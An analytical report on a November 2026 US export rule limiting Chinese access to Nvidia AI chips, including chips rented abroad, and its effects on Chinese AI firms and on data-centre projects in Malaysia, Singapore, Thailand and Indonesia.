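Tencent says it can manage without Nvidia for inference, the running of finished models for users. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, told analysts this now takes a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese-made chips. He saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, which mostly sells inference. But Lau said training the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's own AI model, would take longer.

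Independent comparisons are less encouraging. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, finds Nvidia's best chips five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. He thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

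A company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this requires more electricity and more difficult engineering. The supply of chips is also limited, because AI chip designers must compete with phone and car companies for production capacity at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung.

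ByteDance might also ask the data-centre operators it rents from in Malaysia or Thailand to install Chinese chips. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre specialist quoted by Yicai Global, expects some operators in the region to try this, though he says the chips need time to mature. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, so an operator that installed them might endanger its supply of American chips.

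### Exempt work and other countries

The exemption for recommender systems should help ByteDance more than Alibaba or Tencent, because TikTok depends on recommending videos. ByteDance could keep that work on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and move its model training to China. But the sellers' reported condition applies to any capacity rented to a Chinese company, so a data center operator whose tenant runs only exempt work might still have trouble getting new servers.

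Moving to another country avoids only the country licence. Norway is not among the five listed countries, but 2,000 B200s at the Norwegian site still need a data-centre licence if ByteDance uses them for anything other than recommendation. Garcia Herrero says ByteDance's data centres in Finland could also come under the rule, and that deals in Japan are already under review.

Norway nearly became subject to both requirements. Days before BIS published the rule, 황, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that a draft listed seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. BIS dropped those two, but the Commerce secretary could still add them.

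ByteDance could also try to rent chips in the United States, which the data-centre licence does not appear to cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research organisation, notes that BIS has few ways to restrict such access, but an American provider would have to accept the political risk.

### Will the rule slow Chinese AI?

James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said that Chinese AI companies are "still heavily dependent on the most frontier Nvidia chips" and that the rule cuts off a huge part of their access. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent by the end of 2027. About two-thirds of that rented computing power is in Southeast Asia.

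ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures probably come from the same study. If so, dividing them by the percentages gives China's total, which allows a rough estimate of what the rule could take away.

| Scenario | Rented abroad | All other chips | Total, in millions of H100-equivalents |
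|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| End of 2027, as forecast before the rule | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| End of 2027, if renting stays at the 2026 level | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| End of 2027, if all renting stops | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

On these assumptions, the rule would leave China with 21 per cent less computing power than forecast if it only stopped renting from growing, and 32 per cent less if it ended renting altogether. That would be a serious slowdown, but even in the worst case China's total at the end of 2027 would be more than a third higher than in 2026.

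The table could overstate or understate the loss. The 6 million other chips may include H200s that Nvidia has stopped shipping, which would make the loss greater. The loss would be smaller if BIS licensed some rentals or Chinese factories made more chips than expected. H100-equivalents are also a crude unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate them by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, which leaves out memory and software. Both matter for training, so losing a rented Nvidia chip probably hurts more than the table implies.

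The effect would also be uneven. Lau's remark that the rule "sets everyone back in China" was about training, while Tencent expects Chinese chips to cover inference. ByteDance looks more exposed than Alibaba, which is likely to have its own chip supply, but nobody outside ByteDance knows how much of its training depends on rented machines.

### Will it speed the switch to Chinese chips?

Lau also predicted that the controls would "speed up" the development of China's chip industry. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies would build with domestic servers in 2027, even if that meant slower progress and lower returns, because none of the large internet companies dares to fall behind.

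The companies want chips and have money to spend. Tencent's capital expenditure rose by 527 per cent in the third quarter, to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), and Alibaba's rose by 60 per cent, to 50.5 billion yuan. But extra orders can't quickly increase SMIC's manufacturing capacity, and Alibaba expects T-Head's production to increase substantially only in 2027 or 2028.

It is also hard to say how much of the switch the rule will cause, because Alibaba already had good reasons to use T-Head's chips. It was promoting its newest chip in September, two months before the rule, and Wu expects its cloud profit margins to improve as it buys fewer chips from other companies.

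The rule could therefore both slow Chinese AI and speed the switch. Alibaba forecasts slower growth in its next financial year and a recovery in the second half of 2028, once it has more of its own chips. Feith's projection of a widening gap is a reason to doubt that the recovery will come so soon. If Nvidia's chips improve faster than China's, Chinese companies could be making many more chips in 2028 and still be further behind.

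### Will it mainly hurt American sales?

In May 2026, six months before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment set out the case against restricting remote access. Renting preserved the market share of American cloud services, let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, and allowed it to threaten to cut off their access. The United States loses these advantages when a Chinese company moves its training to T-Head or Huawei chips in China.

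In the short term, lost sales look like the weakest of these objections. CNAS (2026), another American research organisation, wrote in the same month that American AI companies "can't get enough" AI chips. If that is still true, sellers can redirect most of what Chinese customers would have used. Early prices are consistent with this. Stan reports that the cost of renting a B300 had fallen by only about 7 per cent in a month, even though thousands of chips had come up for sale. But that month began before the rule took effect, and prices may fall further as the February deadline approaches.

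The long-term objection is harder to test. Engineers who spend two years adapting their models to Chinese chips may not return to Nvidia when they are allowed to, and sales figures from 2026 cannot show whether they will. The concern about visibility is easier to answer, because an operator that applies for a data-centre licence has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and BIS can set conditions. If BIS refuses nearly every application, though, the United States will lose both its information about those customers and its leverage over them.

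Beijing has called the restrictions on remote access "economic coercion" and threatened countermeasures. Garcia Herrero notes that a trade truce between China and the United States ends on 10 January 2027, and that China's dominance of rare earths gives it considerable leverage. The rule could become part of a bargain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either strict enforcement of the chip controls or a more transactional approach to China. ByteDance's landlords may therefore have to decide whether to keep their largest tenant before they know how strictly the United States will apply the rule.

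## Malaysia's data-centre projects

Many of the landlords with Chinese tenants are in Malaysia, especially in Johor. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Companies have not yet built most of the capacity that Malaysia has approved, so the November rule matters more for future data centres there than for existing ones.

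### What Malaysia has approved and what is running

Malaysia's investment figures count approvals, not money spent. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $29 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. These projects made up 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved in that period. Approvals for data-centre and cloud projects totalled RM1.25 billion in all of 2021.

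Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) gives a total of RM385.7 billion in approvals from 2021 to June 2026. Approvals from July to September add RM27.7 billion, for a total of about RM413 billion, or $99 billion. That fits the figure of nearly $100 billion and suggests that this figure also consists of approvals.

By November Malaysia had approved 117 data centres, of which 55 were operating, according to a caption in Tan's article. The other 62 were under construction or only planned, and there seems to be no published count of each.

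Malaysia's data-centre boom is still at an early stage. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 4 November that the 117 data centres would together need up to 23,500 megawatts, more than the 2024 peak demand of about 20,000 megawatts on the whole Peninsular Malaysia grid. Teoh puts current capacity at 1,400 megawatts, about 6 per cent of the 23,500. Developers were unlikely to build all the approved capacity soon, regardless of what BIS did.

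Nobody appears to have published how much of the capacity needs covered chips. Malaysian data centres also run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping, which don't depend on AI servers. The investment total doesn't show the share either. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ordered racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips at about $3.2 million each, and one rack draws roughly 0.13 megawatts. At that price, the approved $99 billion would buy racks drawing about 4,000 megawatts, with nothing left for land or buildings. The approvals can therefore include AI servers for at most about a sixth of the planned 23,500 megawatts. Developers may expect tenants to bring their own servers, or much of the space may be for ordinary machines or for later phases that nobody has paid for.

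### American cloud companies

American cloud companies are in the best position under the November rule, because sellers can send them servers without a country licence. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has cited a $15 billion Google project as an example of American investment in Malaysia. Nobody seems to have reported a delay to the project. If the halt covers American buyers, Google could still be less affected than other companies, because it designs its own AI chips.

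Because the exemption favours American tenants that own their servers, it could also take business from local cloud providers.

President Trump announced in November that he wanted to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad, to keep AI infrastructure in the United States. The details are not settled, though Xinhua mentions a proposed tax. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimates that American cloud companies could move about 36 per cent of their overseas capacity home. It sees obstacles to moving the rest, including local regulations, power shortages in the United States and the delay users notice when a server is far away.

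Kenanga applied this estimate to Malaysia and concluded that the plan could affect about 10 per cent of the country's planned capacity. That implies that American cloud companies account for 10 ÷ 0.36, or about 28 per cent, of the capacity it identified. The companies that can most easily get chips into Malaysia are thus those Trump wants to keep in the United States. Kenanga doesn't expect much clarity about his plan until 2027.

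### YTL and the cloud providers

YTL Power, the listed company that holds the Malaysian conglomerate YTL's data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion), in the week of 10 November. According to Teoh, investors were trying to work out how much of the business depended on Megaspeed. One analyst asked whether YTL could enforce its contracts and find other tenants.

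The fall exceeded the $897 million of rent that Megaspeed's group had agreed to pay YTL over seven years. Only part of that rent would have been profit, so losing the lease alone could hardly justify the fall. Investors may have overestimated the lease's value, worried about American penalties and the supply of chips, or reacted to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. The shares fell before BIS filed the rule and about two weeks before the Financial Times reported the halt.

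YTL is one of Nvidia's cloud partners as well as a landlord. On 21 November it said it was unaffected by the American curbs, SoyaCincau reported. That is unlikely to hold for new orders, because YTL has its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur, so anyone who sends it covered chips needs a country licence.

Smaller AI cloud providers have the same problem and less other income to rely on while they wait. An executive at a Malaysian investment bank told Teoh that data-centre companies still saw more demand than they could meet, "but if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) A provider that ordered servers in October could now have a finished hall and an electricity contract but no computing capacity to rent out.

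No Malaysian provider appears to have said publicly how many servers it is waiting for. Four days after news of the halt, The Star wrote in *Is Malaysia's data centre boom already over?* (2026) that the reported suspension raised serious questions about the country's ambitions.

### Landlords with Chinese tenants

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. Nobody can check this estimate against official records because Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users. The estimate falls within the 32 to 63 per cent range that Garcia Herrero gives for Chinese-linked capacity in four Southeast Asian countries.

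Only part of the 700 megawatts is at risk, since some of it presumably powers ordinary servers and some of the tenants' work won't need a data-centre licence.

Only one break with a tenant is well documented. In late November the Singapore company DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia. Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026) carried the Bloomberg report, which relied on unnamed sources. The 18 megawatts are about 1.3 per cent of Malaysia's current data-centre capacity, but enough for more than 13,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

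DayOne began contacting lenders on 24 November, just after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, so the blacklisting is the most likely reason. The decision is weak evidence of what DayOne will do with ByteDance, which BIS has not blacklisted and which apparently provides most of DayOne's revenue.

A landlord that loses a Chinese tenant may recover faster than a cloud provider that can't get servers, because the landlord can offer the space and electricity to an American company that brings its own machines under the exemption. But it would have to find one willing to pay a similar rent, and other landlords will be looking for the same tenants.

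Planned sites are more vulnerable because their developers still have to raise money. Samuel Tan, who runs Olive Tree Property Consultants, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expects projects to have difficulty if they rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules.

A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity that companies in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for "may not happen" because of the new rules. He did not list the projects. He also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, half of it meant for Chinese clients, because the potential profit could exceed the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity was therefore a bet on future demand, and part of it might have gone unbuilt even without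 the American rules.

By early December, no developer appears to have announced cancelling or postponing a named Malaysian project because of the rule or the halt. This is weak evidence that projects are safe, because developers still negotiating with banks and tenants have little reason to announce bad news.

### Problems that came before the rule

In July, months before the halt, residents protested against a data-centre complex at the southern tip of Johor. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026) describes the protests as the first of their kind in the country. In Selangor, the richest state, the burden of data centres on local communities had also become a political issue. A BIS licence would not settle these disputes, which concern the electricity, water and other resources that data centres use.

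Approvals had also slowed, from an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 to RM27.7 billion in the third quarter, a fall of 42 per cent. One very large project can distort a quarter's total, so this may not be a trend. But because approvals had already fallen, a low figure for the last quarter of 2026 would not by itself be evidence of damage from the rule.

On 18 November, The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns. The dates help identify which events the rule and the halt could have caused.

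| Event | Date | Possible role of the rule or the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in Johor and political dispute in Selangor | By July 2026 | None |
| Fall in quarterly approvals | July to September 2026 | Probably none |
| Fall in YTL Power's shares | 10 to 13 November | Investors may have expected the rule; the halt played no part |
| Banks stall about half of new data-centre loans | By 13 November | Banks were waiting for the expected rule; the halt played no part |
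| DayOne begins to drop Speedmatrix | From 24 November | Mainly the blacklisting |
| Server deliveries stop | By 26 November | Both |

The halt has so far made little difference to most Malaysian buyers, because their orders needed a country licence under the rule anyway. It would add to the rule's effect if it delayed American orders that are exempt from the licence requirement, or if Nvidia kept withholding servers after BIS had licensed them.

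### The government's first response

In April 2025, Malaysian police opened an investigation into American allegations that buyers were obtaining chips illicitly and sending them on through Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The police wanted to know whether the country was a transit hub and whether local companies were acting as proxies.

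The trade ministry took longer to act on Speedmatrix. On 10 November Johari said the company was not under investigation, because no foreign authority had sent credible evidence or a formal request. Two days later he told reporters that he could not see which law would allow him to investigate companies that bought chips for their own data centres.

Malaysia requires a permit to send American AI chips out of the country but no licence to import them. A company that imported servers and rented them to Alibaba while keeping them in Malaysia would not have needed the permit.

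Johari said the same day, 12 November, that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of chips they were bringing in. Inspectors could later use this information to check whether the chips were still there.

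As Johari described it, the law would not show who uses the chips over a network, which determines whether a site needs a data-centre licence. It is also unclear whether the law would cover the 55 data centres already operating. The government appears not to have published a draft by early December.

On 13 November the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips, and denied that its visits to Speedmatrix's sites had cleared the company. By 18 November, two days after BIS filed the rule, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. The threat of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion may have hastened the change, although no Malaysian official has said so.

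Johari also said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the American rules. He wanted Washington to clarify how the licences worked and what the rules meant for data centres that serve third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia would notify all 117 projects once the United States had officially communicated the requirements. The rule took effect on 19 November, so operators risked breaking it if they waited for the notice.

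He had still received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and asked anyone making the accusation to produce the shipping manifests. A day later, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

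### The advisory and the missing list of buyers

On 24 November, after the blacklisting, the ministry said the investment authority would advise data centres to exclude the seven listed companies. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) says Malaysia "ordered" operators to do this, but Tan, who quotes the ministry's statement, calls it advice. A landlord would probably have a stronger legal reason to end a signed lease if the government had ordered the exclusion.

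On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules without proper records of the customers.

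A government can't always tell from customs declarations who is importing AI servers. Each declaration names an importer, but that may be a freight company or a reseller, and a server full of AI chips can have the same tariff code as an ordinary one.

The United States is better placed to make a list. BIS will receive the names of buyers in applications for country licences, and the monthly reports on exempt shipments should cover American companies. It could ask Nvidia and the server makers about older shipments. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Commerce Department can release them when that is in the national interest. The American government does not appear to have answered Johari's request publicly.

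A list of delivered servers would help Malaysia detect diversion, because inspectors could compare it with the servers still in the data centres. It would help less with remote access, because a record that YTL or DayOne's tenant bought a server doesn't show which company rents it.

### What Anwar accepted and what he rejected

In parliament the same day, Anwar accepted the American condition on where American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia. He refused any condition that would prevent Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump this at a meeting in Manila, according to The Straits Times. He also said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

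The November rule contains neither of these conditions, so he was probably describing wider trade talks with Washington in which chips are one subject.

Under his position, Malaysia can still approve a Chinese company's data centre in Johor and provide the land, water and electricity. The company could fill the building with ordinary servers, or with Chinese AI chips if it accepted the risk of American penalties. But only BIS can license new Nvidia chips for the building, whether the Chinese company buys them or rents them from a Malaysian owner.

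Malaysia can also decide how much to help with enforcement. It could refuse to let American officials inspect data centres in Johor, but that would invite the penalties BIS has threatened for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has instead told operators to comply.

Anwar's refusal would matter most if Washington asked Malaysia to turn away Chinese data-centre investors altogether. BIS cannot impose such a ban through its own licences, so the United States would need Malaysia's agreement. China was among the three largest foreign investors in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM38 billion across all industries, compared with about RM60 billion from the United States. Anwar therefore has a reason to avoid choosing between the two.

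On 6 December Anwar told Johari and the second finance minister, Ameer Hamzah, to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them. He said in a speech that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He was talking about semiconductor factories, which employ far more people than data centres do. The November rule could affect some of these factories through its stricter checks on companies that package advanced chips.

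Anwar said the situation was under control and that Malaysia was still negotiating. He had discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped to raise them with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto. He argued that a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case.

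## Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia need the same two licences as Malaysia but have different things at stake. Singapore has little room for new data centres, and companies based there buy many servers to install in other countries. Thailand has approved many projects, and one Chinese company may account for more than half of their value. In Indonesia, telecom groups are building much of the AI computing capacity that the government wants for national use.

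Chinese involvement also varies by country. Garcia Herrero links more than 45 per cent of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand to China, compared with 32 per cent for those two countries, Singapore and Indonesia combined. The average for Singapore and Indonesia must therefore be much lower. If Malaysia and Thailand have half of the total capacity, for example, that average is at most 19 per cent.

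### Singapore's own data centres

Singapore had more than 1,400 megawatts of data-centre capacity in May 2024, according to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the industry. Malaysia has about as much now. Singapore's government limits growth because land and electricity are scarce. It paused approvals in 2019, and since 2022 companies have had to compete for permits. In its 2024 plan, the government promised at least 300 megawatts more, a little over 1 per cent of what Malaysia's 117 approved data centres would need.

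Two of the four winning bidders in the first competition, in 2023, had Chinese links. The winners were the American companies Equinix and Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between ByteDance and the Australian operator AirTrunk. Together they won about 80 megawatts. GDS's international business later became DayOne, the landlord that apparently gets most of its revenue from ByteDance.

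Nobody appears to have published how many AI chips these buildings contain, but a rough estimate is possible. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that only 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips were in use in Singapore in 2025. Nvidia's revenue was a little over $200 billion in the financial year to January 2026, so 1 per cent is about $2 billion. At the $3.2 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 rack, $2 billion would buy about 625 racks, or 45,000 chips. The true number could easily be half or double that, because Nvidia also sells older and cheaper chips and the racks contain other companies' parts.

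Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects the November rule to create a "two-tier operating environment", with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom company, rents out Nvidia chips and would be in the tier that needs licences.

Garekar also describes an exemption for online retailers and social media companies, citing Singapore's Sea Limited as an example. The exemption is for recommender systems and applies only to the data-centre licence. Sea would not need that licence for its own use of chips anyway, because its headquarters are in Singapore. Anyone who sends Sea covered chips for Singapore or Indonesia still needs a country licence, even if the chips only rank products in its online shop.

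American ownership could become more valuable as a result. Garcia Herrero reports that American private-equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre operators and that all four operators may be sold. An operator might qualify for the exemption under an American parent but lose it if a Singaporean company bought it. This would matter only to operators that buy chips themselves, and most just rent out space.

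No company in Singapore appears to have named a project there that is waiting for Nvidia servers.

### Bought in Singapore, installed elsewhere

Companies that run data centres across Southeast Asia often put their head office in Singapore, which has international banks and a predictable legal system. The Singapore company signs the order, receives the invoice and borrows the money. The server maker may then send the machines straight from Taiwan to Johor or Jakarta. The seller records the sale as Singaporean, although the servers never enter the country.

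Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its revenue there in 2025, according to Tham. If revenue and chip numbers roughly correspond, only about one in twenty of the chips sold through Singapore is in use there.

Several companies affected by the November rule do business in other countries through Singapore entities. Megaspeed is a Singapore company, but its largest known orders were for Malaysia. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rents its B200 chips in Norway. Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud provider, borrows through Zankore Hypercloud Singapore.

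When a Singapore company orders servers, the need for a country licence depends on where they are going. If it orders servers for sites in Singapore, Johor and Tokyo, the deliveries to Singapore and Johor need a country licence, but the delivery to Tokyo does not. The Tokyo servers can pass through Singapore without one because American export rules treat goods in transit as exports to their final destination. They would still need a data-centre licence if the Tokyo site supplied enough computing power to a Chinese company.

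It is less clear how the halt applies to such a company. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped shipments to the four countries, which would not affect the Tokyo order. But according to The Straits Times, Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those countries that their orders would not ship, which would include the Singapore buyer in this example. A server maker that sorted its orders by billing address could have stopped deliveries to places that the country licence doesn't cover.

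Wong expects the rule to reduce the volume of chips shipped through Singapore and thinks the country can manage that. He is more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres in Singapore use. American officials are concerned about servers they suspect Singapore companies of diverting, most of which went elsewhere.

### What Singapore's government said

Singapore's trade ministry, now called the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry, and its digital ministry issued a joint statement within hours of the rule's announcement on 16 November. They said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls.

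Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the rule on 17 November with Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that decides licence applications. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for trusted access.

Neither government appears to have defined "trusted access". It could mean quicker licences, advance approval for named companies, or Singapore's removal from the list. BIS created an advance approval scheme in 2024 that allowed it to vet a foreign data centre once and then let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

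Teo also played down the damage to relations with the United States. She said in San Francisco that it was useful to look at the whole relationship, not just one part of it (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She was encouraged that American AI companies were still expanding in Singapore, where OpenAI opened a laboratory in May and Anthropic an office in October. But their staff can use chips in other countries, so these openings don't show that Singapore will get more servers.

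Singapore Customs, which is working with the police on the investigation into server declarations, does not appear to have made a separate statement about the November rule.

The government's most concrete offer came from Wong, who said Singapore could help American inspectors check how companies there use advanced chips, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. Inspectors could then count servers in Singapore, but they would need Malaysia's cooperation to count those that a Singapore company had installed in Johor.

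On 27 November, the day after news of the halt, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said Singapore had a fairly comprehensive system for monitoring companies but no information about some of their activities abroad. "We can't do investigations in other countries," he said (Lim, 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*).

Gan also said the government had not confirmed that Nvidia had halted shipments to Singapore, but he did not deny it. He said officials were reviewing how to strengthen regulation and monitoring but had not decided on any measures. One option, which Gan did not propose, would be to require Singapore companies to report where they install the servers they buy. This would fill part of the gap he described.

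### Thailand's approved projects

Thailand had 42 data centres in February, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). The number that contain AI servers does not appear to be public.

Estimates of planned investment are hard to reconcile. TDRI, a Thai policy research institute, puts the large data-centre projects at 750 billion baht (about $22 billion), according to Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026), and Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) gives the same total. But in 2026 Thailand approved a project by ByteDance's TikTok worth 842 billion baht, so the 750 billion cannot include all of it.

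The lower figure may be out of date, or it may leave out TikTok's project. If it leaves out the project, the combined total is about 1.59 trillion baht ($47 billion), and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, accounts for 53 per cent of it. If the projects then go ahead as approved, ByteDance would matter more to Thailand's future capacity than Chinese companies as a group do to its present capacity.

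American, Chinese and Thai companies all sell cloud services in Thailand. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) cites an unnamed person in the Thai technology industry who expected the American companies to suffer least. Some business customers may move to the American providers for more certain access to the latest chips. Chinese providers could find it harder to expand with American chips and may turn to Chinese ones.

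The same person expected Thai operators to spend more on checking customers, including on verification systems and staff who know the foreign regulations. Operators may also have to leave some machines idle if they cannot serve certain customers. Idle machines could cost them more than the checks, because an operator's loan payments and most of its other costs stay the same when a tenant leaves.

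On the day the rule took effect, The Nation Thailand's source said that projects being planned or built could face delays or changes, particularly if they depend on Chinese technology companies as customers. The source did not name any projects.

TikTok's project is the largest that might need servers covered by the halt, but nobody appears to have reported a delay to it. Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary planned to install GB200 racks in Bangkok in 2025 and is now on the Entity List. A loan for one Thai data centre has stalled.

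### How Thai officials assessed the rule

Thai officials mostly said the effect would be small. Chayawadee Chai-anant, an assistant governor of the central bank, said on 17 November that the impact should be limited if Thai businesses could meet American requirements and clarify their investments. She acknowledged that future data-centre investment could suffer, and the bank planned to talk to businesses before assessing the impact more fully.

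Her condition may be hard to meet because a Thai operator's customer could rent a cluster of chips and give a company in China access to it, as The Nation Thailand's source pointed out.

Thailand's commerce ministry said on 18 November that the United States was not banning exports and would license them case by case. It added that only 0.7 per cent of the chips Thailand imports come from the United States, Bangkokbiznews reported.

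Thailand's share of chips from the United States is a poor measure of its exposure. A server built in Taiwan enters Thailand as a Taiwanese computer, but the November rule still covers it if it contains restricted Nvidia chips. Thailand could import thousands of these servers without changing that share, so the figure understates its dependence on American technology. Nvidia's sales records are also misleading for Singapore, because they make its use of chips look larger than it is.

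Despite the low percentage, the ministry wanted talks with Washington to clarify the licensing criteria and exemptions, because it was worried about investment in data centres and the AI industry.

Santitarn Sathirathai, speaking for the finance ministry the same day, said getting AI chips might take somewhat longer but there was no need to panic. According to Posttoday's *สันติธาร ชี้สหรัฐคุมชิป AI* (2026), he thought the rule fitted Thailand's efforts to bring order to its data-centre industry.

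The Board of Investment, which approves incentives for large projects, went furthest, saying on 19 November that the rule would not affect Thailand. It reasoned that the projects it had approved were transparent and the main digital investors were American companies with reporting standards (Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)).

This is right about the American projects, for which sellers don't need a country licence. It is hard to reconcile with TikTok's 842 billion baht or with Garcia Herrero's estimate. Perhaps the board was counting companies instead of money, or didn't consider TikTok one of its main digital investors. Transparency should help a licence application, but it doesn't remove the need for a licence.

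All four assessments came at least a week before the Financial Times reported the halt, so the officials were judging a licence requirement that might slow deliveries. TDRI was more worried on 4 December. It saw a threat to Thailand's large data-centre projects and sorted the risks into three groups, according to how much companies depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies.

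### Indonesia's national computing plans

Indonesia wants AI computing capacity within its borders. In August 2025 a draft government roadmap proposed a sovereign AI fund, which Danantara, the state investment fund, would mainly manage. Telecom companies have done much of the actual buying.

In April 2024, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, one of Indonesia's largest mobile operators, announced a $200 million AI centre with Nvidia in the Javanese city of Surakarta. Its subsidiary Lintasarta rents out Nvidia chips under the name GPU Merdeka, after the Indonesian word for independence. The state-controlled operator Telkom has worked with Singtel on a data centre on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) links to an earlier story about a $5 billion investment in an AI data centre overseen by BP Batam, the island's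 development authority.

There appears to be no reliable public total of the AI chips in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $100 million, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was due to use them. The seller was Aivres, the Californian company that later took Speedmatrix's orders.

Thirty-two racks contain 2,304 chips, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of

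2,304 × 40,000 = 92,160,000,

or nearly eight times the threshold for a data-centre licence. If INF Tech was still using all of them on 19 November 2026, the service needs a licence by 17 February unless the work is exempt. Whether it was doesn't seem to be publicly known.

The case also shows how a Chinese tenant can help pay for computing capacity in Indonesia. If a foreign company has agreed to rent the chips, an operator can buy more than local customers need, and local users may get them later. If BIS refuses data-centre licences, Indonesian operators will have to find enough demand at home or attract customers from other countries.

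Zankore is the Indonesian company most visibly affected by the rule. It arranged a $3.1 billion loan in September, and banks are now questioning the legal status of its chip purchases, according to *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心* (方承業, 2026). The Qatari telecom company Ooredoo owns 49 per cent of Zankore, and Nokia and Nvidia also back it.

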